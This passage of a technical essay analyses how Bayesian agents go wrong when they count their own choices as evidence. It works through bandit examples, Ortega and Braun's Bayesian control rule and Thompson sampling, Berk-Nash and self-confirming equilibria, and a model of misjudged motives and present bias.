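The printed records still let us compare the two updates on the same data. In the first run, arm 3 paid out on 5 of its 19 pulls, about what we would expect from a bad arm. From this record, the conditioning update gives odds of about 6 billion to one that arm 3 is the best, while the intervening update gives odds of about 65,000 to one that it is not.

In the third run, the program tried arm 1 once, in the tenth round, and that arm paid out. The program then went straight back to arm 2, which had paid out twice in five pulls. At that point, the conditioning update gives arm 2 a probability of 0.98 and arm 1 less than 0.01, while the intervening update gives arm 2 about 0.05 and arm 1 about 0.41.

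### When a false belief sustains itself

Ortega and colleagues report only the runs, but their likelihoods also determine when the error can persist indefinitely despite feedback. The condition derived here is not in their paper. Suppose the program is convinced that arm 3 is the best when arm 1 actually is. It then acts as the expert would if arm 3 were the best. Whether the error persists depends on how the log-odds on arm 3 against arm 1 change in an average round.

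The log-odds here are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Pulling arm 3 adds ln 6 to the log-odds of the false belief through the action term, and pulling arm 1 subtracts ln 6. The observations count against the false belief in both cases. Arm 3 pays out a quarter of the time instead of the three quarters expected under that belief, and arm 1 pays out three quarters of the time instead of the expected quarter. Each payout or failure moves the log-odds up or down by ln 3, for an average loss of 0.5 ln 3 ≈ 0.55 nats per pull.

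| Arm pulled | How often | Action term | Average observation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 (believed best) | 0.6 | +ln 6 | −0.55 |
| Arm 1 (really best) | 0.1 | −ln 6 | −0.55 |
| The other three together | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all the arms, the action term adds (0.6 − 0.1) × ln 6 = 0.90 nats a round, and the observation term adds −0.7 × 0.55 = −0.38. The false belief therefore gains about 0.51 nats a round on average, even though the rewards are evidence against it.

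Further rounds can correct a bad prior, but this error can grow with repeated choices. Suppose two programs both start at 99:1 in favour of arm 3 over arm 1. The first treats its own actions as interventions, so its log odds fall by 0.38 nats a round and it returns to even odds after about twelve rounds. The second conditions on its actions, and by then it has typically reached about 45,000:1.

A more erratic expert would make the program's actions weaker evidence. Let the expert pull the best arm with probability $p$ and each of the other four with probability $q = (1-p)/4$. The false belief sustains itself if

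$$(p - q)\ln\frac{p}{q} > (p + q) \times 0.5 \ln 3$$

The two sides are equal when $p = 3q$, which gives $p = 3/7$, or about 0.43. If the program believes that the expert finds the best arm less often than this, the rewards will eventually correct it. The expert in the paper has $p = 0.6$, well above this threshold.

It is not a coincidence that the ratio at the threshold is 3, the same as the ratio of the two payout rates, 0.75 and 0.25. Let $r = p/q$ be the ratio of the action likelihoods and $\rho$ the ratio of the payout rates, where the two rates add up to 1. Dividing the inequality by $p + q$ gives

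$$\frac{r-1}{r+1}\ln r > \frac{\rho-1}{\rho+1}\ln \rho$$

Both sides of the inequality are the same increasing function, evaluated at $r$ and $\rho$, so the condition reduces to $r > \rho$ for any number of arms. The false belief lasts if, under the program's model, its choices separate good arms from bad ones more sharply than the payouts do. If the arms paid out 90% and 10% of the time, $\rho$ would be 9, and the false belief would no longer last with an expert whose ratio is 6.

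For problems without this symmetry, let $k$ be the false hypothesis that the agent acts on, $\theta^*$ the true one and $Q$ the real distribution of observations. If the true hypothesis predicts the observations correctly, the false belief gains on it when

$$D\big(P(a \mid k) \,\|\, P(a \mid \theta^*)\big) > \sum_a P(a \mid k)\, D\big(Q(o \mid a) \,\|\, P(o \mid k, a)\big)$$

The left side is a divergence, so it is never negative. An agent that acts as a hypothesis prescribes will therefore, on average, produce actions that favour that hypothesis. The action term averages zero only if the hypotheses predict the same actions.

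A simulation in Ortega and Braun's 2009 paper lies far beyond the threshold. Its two hypotheses make opposite predictions. Under one, an action of 1 is nine times as likely as an action of 0, but an observation of 1 is only 1.5 times as likely as an observation of 0. The other reverses these odds. For an agent convinced of the wrong hypothesis, the action term is 2.54 bits a round and the observation term only 0.12 bits. Ortega and Braun measured how far the agent's predicted actions and observations were from those of an agent built for the true environment. When the agent conditioned on its actions, this distance went to zero in some runs and to about 2.65 bits, the largest possible value, in the others. When it treated them as interventions, the distance always went to zero, but much more slowly, because the agent had only the 0.12 bits a round to learn from.

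### Maximising, skewed priors and scarce feedback

The threshold of 0.43 applies to a program that samples. If the program instead always pulls the arm it thinks best, the action term is the full ln $r$ in every round, because no opposing pulls weaken it. The rewards still subtract 0.55 nats, so the false belief gains on average once $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. With five arms, an expert reaches that ratio by finding the best arm about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

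A maximising program does even worse with the expert in the paper, because even a failure doubles the odds it assigns to the arm it has just pulled. If it starts with a probability of 0.21 for arm 3 and slightly less than 0.20 for each of the others, it will pull arm 3 in every round, even if every pull fails.

A skewed prior therefore affects the two policies differently. Without feedback, a maximising program ends up certain of whatever it favoured at the start, so priors of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same certainty. If the priors are sound, it's wrong 49% of the time when it starts from 0.51 and 1% of the time when it starts from 0.99. A sampling program can also end up rejecting the hypothesis it first favoured, even if its prior was sound. Starting from a prior of 0.9, it becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the maximiser, which does better only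 because it never departs from its first guess.

The number of choices between observations matters because each choice adds an action term, while only observations correct the agent. For example, suppose an expert pulls the best arm a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. This is below the threshold for a sampling program, because a false belief gains 0.12 nats from each action and loses 0.27 from each reward. But if the program observes the result of only one pull in three, the false belief gains 0.35 nats for every 0.27 it loses, and it sustains itself. An agent that takes many steps before checking any of them can therefore be deluded by an action model that would do no lasting harm if the agent checked every step.

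This assumes that the imagined expert decides afresh each time. Suppose instead that the gardener decides on the first day whether to water and then repeats that decision every day. Once the program has watered once, both hypotheses predict with certainty that it will water again, so the later action terms are zero and the program makes only one mistake, of 2 bits. The total error therefore depends on how many of the program's choices are represented in its model as new decisions by somebody who knows the answer.

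### The theory of learning with a wrong model

An agent that mistakes its own actions for an informed actor's has a wrong model of where those actions come from. In statistics and economics, the general theory of learning with wrong models starts from a result Robert Berk published in 1966. If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs still concentrate on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For example, someone who watches repeated flips of a fair coin, and considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the chance of heads, will become certain of 0.6.

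Berk's data arrive regardless of what the observer does. If the agent's actions influence the data, the best-fitting hypothesis may depend on the actions, while the actions depend on which hypothesis the agent believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the states in which the two are consistent. For a single agent with policy $\pi$, they measure how badly a hypothesis fits by

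$$K(\pi, \theta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D\big(Q(o \mid a) \,\|\, P(o \mid \theta, a)\big)$$

which weights the misfit for each action by how often the agent takes it. A policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal for an agent whose beliefs include only hypotheses that minimise $K$ under that same policy. The paper proves that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. (The proof adds small random variations to the payoffs.) It does not prove that behaviour will settle down.

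In one example, a teacher praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The performances are independent, so a poor one tends to be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the teacher says. She doesn't know about regression to the mean and attributes the change to what she said. Since she mostly criticises poor performances, she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium, she criticises even some performances that are above average.

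The teacher is mistaken about the effects of her actions. She doesn't treat her decision to criticise as evidence of anything, and $K$ contains no action likelihoods. In the terms used here, Esponda and Pouzo's agents already intervene on their actions. But their framework can include the self-confirmation error if we add a copy of the action to what the agent observes. The misfit of each hypothesis then increases by the average of $\ln(1/P(a \mid \theta))$.

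For a program that always pulls arm 3 of the bandit, when arm 1 is really the best, this gives:

| Hypothesis | Misfit from the actions | Misfit from the rewards | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is the best | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| Arm 1 is the best | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The true hypothesis predicts the rewards perfectly but makes the program's own behaviour look very strange, as an expert who knew about arm 1 would hardly keep pulling arm 3. The false hypothesis fits better overall, and if it were true, pulling arm 3 would be optimal. So this is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The same calculation works for every other arm, which gives five equilibria, of which four are bad. Without the action column, only arm 1 is left. (The theory does need every hypothesis to give each possible event at least some probability, or to have close neighbours that do. The infallible expert in prize-or-frog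 violates this, and there Bayes' rule itself broke down.)

In this trap, the program gets data against its belief in every round, because arm 3 pays out too rarely to fit that belief. In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, a false belief survives because the agent's actions never produce data against it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes the distinction precise. Its equilibrium requires beliefs that match the data for every action the agent actually takes, while Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, however poor.

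Other kinds of wrong model need not entrench the agent's beliefs. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study an agent with two models and two actions that uses posterior sampling. When the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model the data from each action favour:

- If each action produces data that favour the model recommending it, the agent ends up certain of one model. Early chance events help to decide which one.
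- If both actions produce data that favour the same model, the agent settles on that one.
- If each action produces data against the model recommending it, the agent never settles.

They illustrate the last case with a firm that underestimates how much its customers care about price. The firm considers a high-demand model, which recommends a high price, and a low-demand model, which recommends a low price. When it charges the high price, it sells less than either model predicts, which favours the low-demand model, so it eventually switches to the low price. It then sells more than either model predicts, which favours the high-demand model, so it eventually switches back. This switching continues however much data the firm collects. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (2025), Esponda and Pouzo extend their theory from single equilibria to sets of actions that justify one another, in order to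 cover behaviour that never settles. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies that extension to language models.

Dai and colleagues' agent also updates only on the rewards. If it counted its own choices as evidence too, each choice would add support for the model that recommended it, which would push every problem towards the first case. Suppose there are two arms, which pay out 75% and 25% of the time, and one of the two models is correct. Each pull of either arm favours the correct model by 0.55 nats on average, so an agent that updates only on the rewards will learn which model is correct. An agent that treats its choices as those of an expert who is right more than 63% of the time adds over 0.55 nats to the wrong model whenever it pulls the wrong arm, so it can become certain of either model. In the same way, the firm that kept switching prices could settle permanently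 on one price if it assumed its past prices were set by somebody who knew the demand. Neither model would fit its sales any better than before.

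## Leaving one's own choices out of the update, and what this does not cure

An agent can avoid the self-confirmation error by leaving the action likelihoods out of its updates. Ortega and Braun developed this idea into a complete method for acting in an unknown environment, the Bayesian control rule. It removes the error but has some drawbacks, and correct updating alone can't fix a false belief that the agent's choices never test.

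### The Bayesian control rule

Each hypothesis $m$ again pairs a possible environment with a policy that would do well there, its specialist. In every round, the agent takes three steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities.
2. It acts as that hypothesis's specialist would.
3. It observes what the world returns and updates on that alone:

$$P(m \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) \propto P(m \mid do(a_{1:t-1}), o_{1:t-1}) \times P(o_t \mid m, h_t, a_t)$$

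Neither the draw nor the action itself changes the probabilities.

The first two steps are posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper about testing two drugs on patients. Thompson suggested that if one drug has probability $P$ of being the better one, a share $P$ of the next patients should get it. A drug that did badly at first through bad luck would then still get further trials.

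For example, suppose that either drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B 40%, or the reverse. A doctor starts at even odds, draws "A is better" and prescribes A. The patient recovers, so the odds on A being better rise to 3:2. For the next patient she draws "B is better" and prescribes B, and the patient does not recover. A failure of B is 1.5 times as likely if A is the better drug, so the odds rise to 9:4, with no adjustment for her decision to prescribe B.

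### What the rule is derived from

Ortega and Braun reached this method by a different route. They asked which single agent would stay closest to the right specialist, on average over the environments it might meet, and measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After any given history, the part of this average that depends on the agent's action probabilities $q(a)$ is

$$-\sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$$

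where $p(a)$ is the average of the specialists' action probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of their hypotheses. This is smallest when $q = p$, so the best agent mixes the specialists in proportion to those weights.

The weight an agent gives each hypothesis depends on how one averages over histories. Ortega and Braun first weighted each history by how often the specialist would produce it, and the solution was an agent that conditions on its own actions. That weighting suits a program that watches a specialist and predicts its next move, but once the program acts for itself, the specialist no longer produces the histories. When they instead treated past actions as interventions, the solution was the Bayesian control rule, in which the weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the observations.

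An agent can do well by this standard by resembling the specialists, even if another agent would earn more. In the last round of a game, an agent has no further use for information and should take the action that looks best, but the rule still draws its action at random. Ortega and Braun say their rule can be seen either as optimal by a new standard or as a rough approximation to maximising expected reward. The approximation is useful because exact maximisation is rarely feasible. With two actions and two possible observations per round, an agent planning twenty rounds ahead faces about a trillion possible histories.

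### When it converges

The Bayesian control rule has converged when the agent acts as the right specialist would. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) proves that this happens for a finite list of hypotheses under two conditions. The first, boundedness, requires the evidence from any set of rounds to stay within a fixed distance of its average, so that the agent can recover from early mistakes. The second, consistency, requires any hypothesis that the agent can't tell apart from the true one while following the true one's policy to prescribe the same actions. The paper describes consistency as a case of the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would make the same choice whether or not something is true doesn't need to find out whether it is.

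These conditions are demanding. Taken literally, boundedness excludes even repeated tosses of a coin, because the deviation of the total evidence from its average grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Most bandit problems violate consistency. An agent that always pulls the best arm never learns whether another arm might be better, and under a hypothesis on which that other arm is better, the right action would be to pull it.

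A later proof by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, needs neither condition. It allows any countable set of environments that includes the true one (the grain-of-truth condition). Their agent keeps each drawn hypothesis for a stretch of rounds before drawing again. They prove that the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The agent's beliefs need only settle on environments that it can't distinguish from the true one.

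The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. It also offers little protection against irreversible mistakes. If every action is equally bad after a disaster, whatever the agent does next is optimal. As Leike and colleagues point out, an agent that meets this standard has to try the dangerous options, since any of them might turn out to be valuable. To show that the agent's average loss per round goes to zero, they have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

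### How it performs

Ortega and Braun tested the control rule on ten-armed bandits with randomly drawn payout rates, averaging the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. A simpler method, which usually pulled the arm that looked best and occasionally a random one, levelled off at pulling the best arm about 60% of the time. A third method used Gittins indices, which give the exact optimum for bandits when future rewards are discounted. It did better than the control rule early on but finished at about the same level. The indices took several hours to compute in advance, while the control rule needed no precomputation.

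Their second test was a 7-by-7 grid in which the agent earns 2.5 for reaching a goal and 1 for crossing certain one-way barriers. The agent can get stuck collecting the small barrier rewards for ever. Over ten runs, the rule ended with an average reward of 0.358 per step, compared with 0.306 for the best of three versions of R-learning, an established method. The rule overtook R-learning only after about 125,000 steps.

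In some environments the control rule is far slower than an optimal agent. Ortega and Braun describe one that gives a reward only after $k$ presses of button A in a row, where any press of B resets the count. A second environment reverses the buttons. An optimal agent presses A $k$ times and switches to B if no reward comes. The control rule starts with equal probability on the two environments and learns nothing until it completes a run, so until then it picks each button with probability 1/2. It needs on the order of $2^k$ presses, or about a million for $k = 20$.

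They suggest keeping the same hypothesis for several steps, as Leike and colleagues' agent does. If the agent redraws only after every 20 presses, its first block has an even chance of earning the reward. If that block fails, the agent rules out the hypothesis it was following, so the second block succeeds. The agent needs 30 presses on average. But no fixed block length works if the required run keeps getting longer. In their example, where the required run grows with the square root of time, an optimal agent succeeds within 100 steps, while in most runs the control rule never succeeds.

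Posterior sampling can also explore too much. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit with one safe arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1, and $n$ other arms, of which one always gives 1 and the rest give nothing. If the safe arm gives 0.99 and $n$ is 100, posterior sampling never pulls the safe arm, because it is not the best arm under any hypothesis. The agent tries about 50 of the others before finding the good one. It loses about 49 in reward by doing so and then gains only 0.01 per round, so it needs about 5,000 rounds to make up the loss.

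### What the agent has to know about its record

The rule leaves out the likelihoods of the agent's own choices, so the agent has to know which entries in its record are its own. For example, the gardener waters thirsty seeds on 80% of days and desert seeds on 20%. She waters a bed four times, then the program takes over and waters it six more times. The record shows ten waterings, and the program's prior odds on thirsty seeds are 3:2.

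| What the program counts as evidence | Odds on "thirsty" |
|---|---|
| The gardener's four waterings | 384:1 |
| None of the ten | 1.5:1 |
| All ten | about 1.6 million:1 |

Only the first row is right. A program that can't tell the gardener's entries from its own must either make the self-confirmation error or ignore what the gardener knew. The program also needs to know what causes what, because an action can change what the agent is trying to learn about, as in the example of the host who hides the prize after the program picks a box.

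The control rule also discards evidence when a choice reflects information missing from the record. Suppose, as before, that a faint smell of frog influences which box the program opens but is never recorded. If the smell makes the program pick the right box 60% of the time, each choice should multiply the odds in favor of the chosen box by 1.5, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. An agent that knows its own policy can keep this evidence by updating with the policy's true likelihoods. These cancel out of the odds only when the choice carries no new information.

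### A false belief that correct updating leaves alone

An agent can choose every round between a safe option, which always pays 0.5, and a risky one. The risky option is either good and always pays 0.7, or bad and always pays 0.2. The agent gives "good" a probability of 0.3, so it expects the risky option to pay

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

A short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next payment, takes the safe option. That option pays 0.5 whether the risky option is good or bad, so the agent learns nothing about the risky option from the payment. Its belief stays at 0.3, and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the risky option is good, the agent loses 0.2 per round, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly and never counts a choice as evidence.

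A second, otherwise identical agent makes the self-confirmation error by treating its own choices as those of an informed actor who takes the risky option with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Each safe choice then divides the odds on "good" by 9, so the agent's belief that the option is good falls from 0.3 to 0.045 after one choice and to 0.005 after two. Both agents make the same choices and receive the same payments, and both might be wrong about the risky option, but only the second has become more confident.

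One can tell the two agents apart by checking whether the belief moves when the agent has observed nothing that bears on it. The first agent's belief doesn't move. The check works best on log-odds, because a probability close to zero barely changes. The second agent's third safe choice lowers its probability by less than half a percentage point, but lowers its log-odds by 3.17 bits, as much as each of the first two did. An absence can also count as an observation. If a good option would probably have attracted a crowd by now, an empty street is evidence that the option is bad.

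### Self-confirming equilibrium

The short-sighted agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined this for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. These beliefs must be correct about what happens during play, but they can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. Since play never reaches those other situations, no player sees anything that contradicts their beliefs.

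Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, adapt the idea to a single agent that faces the same decision repeatedly. An action $a^*$ and a belief $\mu^*$ form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- Subjective best reply: given $\mu^*$, no other action has a higher expected payoff in a single round than $a^*$.
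- Confirmed beliefs: $\mu^*$ gives probability 1 to hypotheses that predict the same long-run observations as the truth, as long as the agent keeps taking $a^*$.

In the safe-or-risky example, choosing the safe option with a belief of 0.3 meets both conditions whether the risky option is good or bad. If the risky option is good, there is a second equilibrium in which the agent takes it and knows that it is good.

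Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the idea with an urn that holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. A bettor who doesn't know these numbers keeps betting on the colour of the next ball, and hears only whether she has won. If she always bets on green, she wins 39% of the time and eventually knows this frequency exactly. She learns from her losses only that the other two colours make up the remaining 61%. If she assumes that these are equally common, at about 31% each, she will stay with green, although betting on black would win half the time.

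The bettor gets plenty of evidence, and it never falls short of her expectations. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in any self-confirming equilibrium, the payoff the agent expects from its action equals its actual average payoff. Checking forecasts against results would therefore expose the deluded bandit program's mistake, but not the bettor's.

They also prove that a belief is confirmed in this sense exactly when Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged after every message the agent thinks it might receive. The proof requires the agent to give at least some probability to a hypothesis that fits the long-run data. This result gives the check on belief movement a theoretical basis. An agent that counts its safe choices ends up almost certain that the risky option is bad, and this belief also meets both conditions for an equilibrium. Applying the definition to the final state alone therefore can't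 reveal whether the agent made the error, but tracking the movement of its log-odds can.

Battigalli and colleagues apply the theory to a 1970s debate about whether a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In their model, the authority picks a planned rate of inflation, and random shocks push actual inflation above or below it. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so the data show a real trade-off between the two. But in one version of the model, the public anticipates planned inflation, so planning more of it has no effect on unemployment. The authority never learns this because it never varies its plan.

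For example, suppose that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, that unemployment averages 5% whatever inflation the authority plans, and that the authority wants to minimise the sum of the squares of the two rates. If it thinks planned inflation works the same way as unexpected inflation, it settles on planned inflation of 2.5%. It expects unemployment to average 5%, and it does. It also believes unemployment would average 6.25% if it planned for zero inflation, but the average would still be 5%. An authority can also make the opposite mistake and keep inflation at zero because it wrongly believes there is no trade-off to exploit, and this belief can sustain itself too.

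### Better feedback cures the trap but may not cure the error

These traps exist because what the agent learns depends on what it does. Battigalli and colleagues show that if the agent gets the same information about the world whatever it chooses, every self-confirming action is the best one available. They give the example of a monopolist that doesn't know how much customers will pay. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the average price is 14 minus the number of units sold, but the monopolist believes it is 8 minus that number. It therefore produces nothing and never sees a price, although producing two units would have earned it an average profit of 4. If a contract obliged it to produce even a small amount, it would see prices and eventually learn the true demand.

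Better feedback might not correct the self-confirmation error. Suppose the risky option now pays either 1 or nothing, with a 70% chance of paying if it is good and a 20% chance if it is bad. The agent sees what the risky option would have paid in every round, even when it takes the safe one. If the option is good, these observations add an average of 0.84 bits per round to the log-odds that it is good. An agent that leaves its own choices out of the update will soon learn this. But an agent that treats each of its safe choices as if an informed actor had made it also subtracts 3.17 bits for each one, so it becomes ever more certain that the option is bad even though it sees the option pay 70% of the time.

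### Patience and the motive to experiment

An agent that cares about later rounds may try the risky option even though it expects to lose by it at first. Return to the version with fixed payments, where one trial settles the matter, and suppose that the agent has $N$ rounds left and values them equally. If the option is good, the agent gains 0.2 in each of the $N$ rounds. If it is bad, the agent loses 0.3 once and goes back to the safe option. With a belief $p$ in "good", the trial is worthwhile if

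$$0.2\,N p > 0.3\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad N > 1.5 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p = 0.3$ the right-hand side is 3.5, so four remaining rounds are enough. The required number is inversely proportional to the odds on "good", so an agent that makes the self-confirmation error multiplies it by 9 with every safe choice:

| Safe choices so far | Belief if the agent counts them | Rounds needed to justify a trial |
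|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 284 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 2,552 |

For example, suppose two agents have contracts for three rounds. A trial isn't worthwhile for either, so both take the safe option three times. Then both contracts are unexpectedly extended by 100 rounds. The agent that left out its choices still has a belief of 0.3 and tries the risky option at once. The agent that counted its choices as evidence would now need more than 2,500 rounds to justify a trial, so it never makes one. Its three safe choices were reasonable at the time, but updating on them removed its reason to experiment.

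Posterior sampling doesn't need this calculation. An agent that follows the control rule draws "good" with probability 0.3 in each round until it has tried the risky option, so its chance of going ten rounds without a trial is under 3%. An agent that makes the error has about a 66% chance of never trying the risky option, however long it continues, because its belief that the option is good and its chance of drawing "good" both fall sharply after the first safe choice or two.

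Patience is less reliable when the results are noisy. If the risky option yields 1 or nothing as before, a good one fails on its first trial 30% of the time. This lowers the agent's belief that the option is good from 0.3 to 0.14, and a second failure would lower it to 0.06. An agent that was willing to try the option once or twice may sensibly give up then, and its belief will stay too low. Battigalli and colleagues make the same point about the bettor, who may try black a few times, lose and go back to green for good. They show that, under some technical conditions, even a patient agent settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, because its beliefs eventually stop changing and experiments are then no longer worth the reward the agent gives up to run them. That equilibrium may not be the best one. According to Leike and colleagues, agents that maximise expected reward under their own prior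 generally explore too little to overcome a bad prior, which is one reason to prefer posterior sampling.

Deliberate experiments are therefore the usual remedy for a learning trap, but Battigalli and colleagues see no easy way to carry them out in public policy. Large experiments can be very expensive, and the results of small ones may not apply to the whole economy.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

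In a learning trap, the agent's belief has no effect on the option it avoids, so a good risky option would still yield 0.7 if the agent tried it years later. A self-fulfilling prophecy differs because acting on the belief makes it true. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

Suppose the risky option is a small supplier, and in any month without orders, a good supplier has a 20% chance of losing its best staff and becoming bad permanently. A buyer starts with a 0.3 probability that the supplier is good and places no orders. That probability falls to 0.24 after one month and 0.19 after two. The buyer's belief should fall even though the buyer has observed nothing, because withholding orders can turn a good supplier bad. This is an exception to the check on belief movement, which works only for things that the agent's choices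 can't affect.

One can still tell the self-fulfilling prophecy from the error by asking what the supplier was like at the start. The buyer's failure to order could not have affected that, so the probability that the supplier was *originally* good should stay at 0.3. A buyer who treats the missing orders as the judgement of someone informed would lower that probability too.

The prophecy also makes later experiments misleading. After a year without orders, the probability that the supplier is still good is only 2%, so if the buyer then places an order, it will almost certainly go badly. That result is weak evidence that the buyer was right all along, because a supplier that was good at the start would probably have become bad by then as well. The probability that the supplier was initially bad rises only from 0.70 to 0.71, whereas the same order a year earlier would have settled the question.

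## People who learn from their own past choices: forgotten reasons and misjudged motives

An agent with a complete record of its observations has nothing to learn from its own choices. People don't keep such records, and they often remember what they did after they have forgotten why. They can then infer something about their reasons from what they did.

### When a remembered act is good evidence

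A woman can drive to town by the north road or the south road, and thinks each is equally likely to be faster. A colleague whose tips are right 70% of the time recommends the north road, so she takes it. A year later she remembers taking the north road, but she has forgotten the tip and how long the drive took. If she knows she was following a tip of this quality, she can work out what it was. She was 7/3 times as likely to take the north road if it is faster than if it is slower, so she should raise the probability that it is faster from 0.5 to 0.7. She is recovering information she had lost, so this is not a self-confirmation error. Later trips that she took only because she remembered this one would add no evidence, since they would all rest on the same tip.

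Suppose instead that she still remembers the tip. The tip alone puts her probability at 0.7, and her choice adds no evidence about the speed of the roads, since she just did what the tip recommended. If she counts the choice as well, she double counts the tip, multiplying her odds by 7/3 twice to get 49:9, a probability of 0.845. Over many such choices, she would expect to be right about 84% of the time but would be right only 70% of the time.

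She also has to know how she makes decisions. Suppose that half the time she takes the north road out of habit, and the other half she follows a tip. She then takes the north road 85% of the time if it is faster and 65% of the time if it is slower, so remembering that she took it should raise her probability only to 0.57. If she wrongly believes she always follows tips, she will still raise it to 0.7, even though her memory is accurate and she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

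### Learning with the wrong idea of one's motives

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, build a theory around this kind of mistake. In their model, a person faces the same kind of decision in every period $t$. Before deciding, he sees a shock

$$s_t = \Theta + \epsilon_t$$

where $\Theta$, the fundamental, is a fixed fact he wants to learn, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise with a normal distribution. For example, $\Theta$ might be how much he enjoys an average evening out, and $s_t$ how appealing this week's invitations are. He then chooses the action $a_t$ that maximises the expected value of $v(a_t, s_t, \Theta)$, which represents his true motives.

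Afterwards he remembers $a_t$ but not $s_t$ or how well the choice turned out. When he looks back, he believes he was maximising a different function, $\tilde v$, which represents the motives he would like to have. He never revises this view of himself. In every other respect he is an ideal Bayesian with a correct prior.

Let $\pi_\theta(s)$ be the action that his true motives recommend when he believes the fundamental is $\theta$ and sees the shock $s$, and let $\tilde\pi_\theta(s)$ be the action that his supposed motives would recommend. If he believes $\tilde\theta$, he takes the action $\pi_{\tilde\theta}(s_t)$. Later he works backwards from that action using the wrong function, and infers the shock

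$$\tilde s_t = \tilde\pi_{\tilde\theta}^{-1}\big(\pi_{\tilde\theta}(s_t)\big)$$

A self-observation equilibrium is a belief that best explains the shocks it leads him to infer. With $f$ for the probability density of the noise, the condition is

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_z \; E\big[\log f(\tilde s_t - z)\big]$$

Because the noise is normal, this means that $\tilde\theta$ equals the average inferred shock. Heidhues and colleagues adapt the idea from Berk-Nash equilibrium and prove that beliefs converge to a self-observation equilibrium in all their main applications.

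The person's acts carry information here because they reflect shocks he has forgotten. If he were right about his motives, he would eventually learn $\Theta$ from his acts alone. He goes wrong because he uses the action likelihood of someone with the motives he thinks he has, much as the program in prize-or-frog used the expert's action likelihood.

### One case worked to its equilibrium

The paper's main application is present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times. Suppose that a man decides each week how many evenings to go out, and that his motives are

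$$v = -\frac{a^2}{2} + \Big(\frac{\Theta}{2} + \frac{s}{2}\Big)a - \beta\kappa a$$

The middle term is the immediate enjoyment. Each evening also has a later cost $\kappa$, which he multiplies by $\beta$ when he decides. Let $\Theta = 5$ and $\kappa = 4$, and suppose that his true $\beta$ is 0.7 but he believes it is 0.9. The number of evenings that maximises $v$, given a belief $\theta$, is

$$a = \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{s}{2} - 2.8$$

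but he thinks that his rule subtracts 3.6 instead of 2.8.

If he starts out believing the truth about $\Theta$, he expects to go out 1.4 evenings a week on average, and actually goes out 2.2. To explain this, he infers shocks that satisfy

$$\frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{\tilde s}{2} - 3.6 = \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{s}{2} - 2.8, \quad \text{so} \quad \tilde s = s + 1.6$$

Each past week seems to him 1.6 points more appealing than it was, so his belief about $\Theta$ settles at 6.6. He then goes out 3.3 + 2.5 − 2.8 = 3.0 evenings a week. This matches the 6.6 − 3.6 = 3.0 evenings he expects, so his behaviour no longer surprises him.

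| How he weighs later costs | Average evenings out |
|---|---|
| At their full value, as he would if he planned ahead | 1.0 |
| At 0.9, as he thinks he does | 1.4 |
| At 0.7, and he knows it | 2.2 |
| At 0.7, but he thinks it is 0.9 | 3.0 |

He now goes out more than even his impatient self would want to if he knew how much he enjoyed it. The rise from 2.2 to 3.0 is gradual because the shocks he infers are less exaggerated while he is still unsure of $\Theta$. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this looks like a growing addiction, although the activity isn't addictive.

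His forecasts are accurate only while his circumstances stay the same. Suppose the later cost of an evening rises from 4 to 5. He expects to cut back by 0.9 evenings a week but cuts back by 0.7. He concludes that he enjoys going out even more than he thought, and his average creeps back up until the reduction is 0.5. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that warnings about smoking may lose some of their effect in this way. If the man moved to a new city with a new, unknown $\Theta$, he would start again with the same overoptimism, because he has learned nothing about his impatience.

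### Why the error usually feeds on itself

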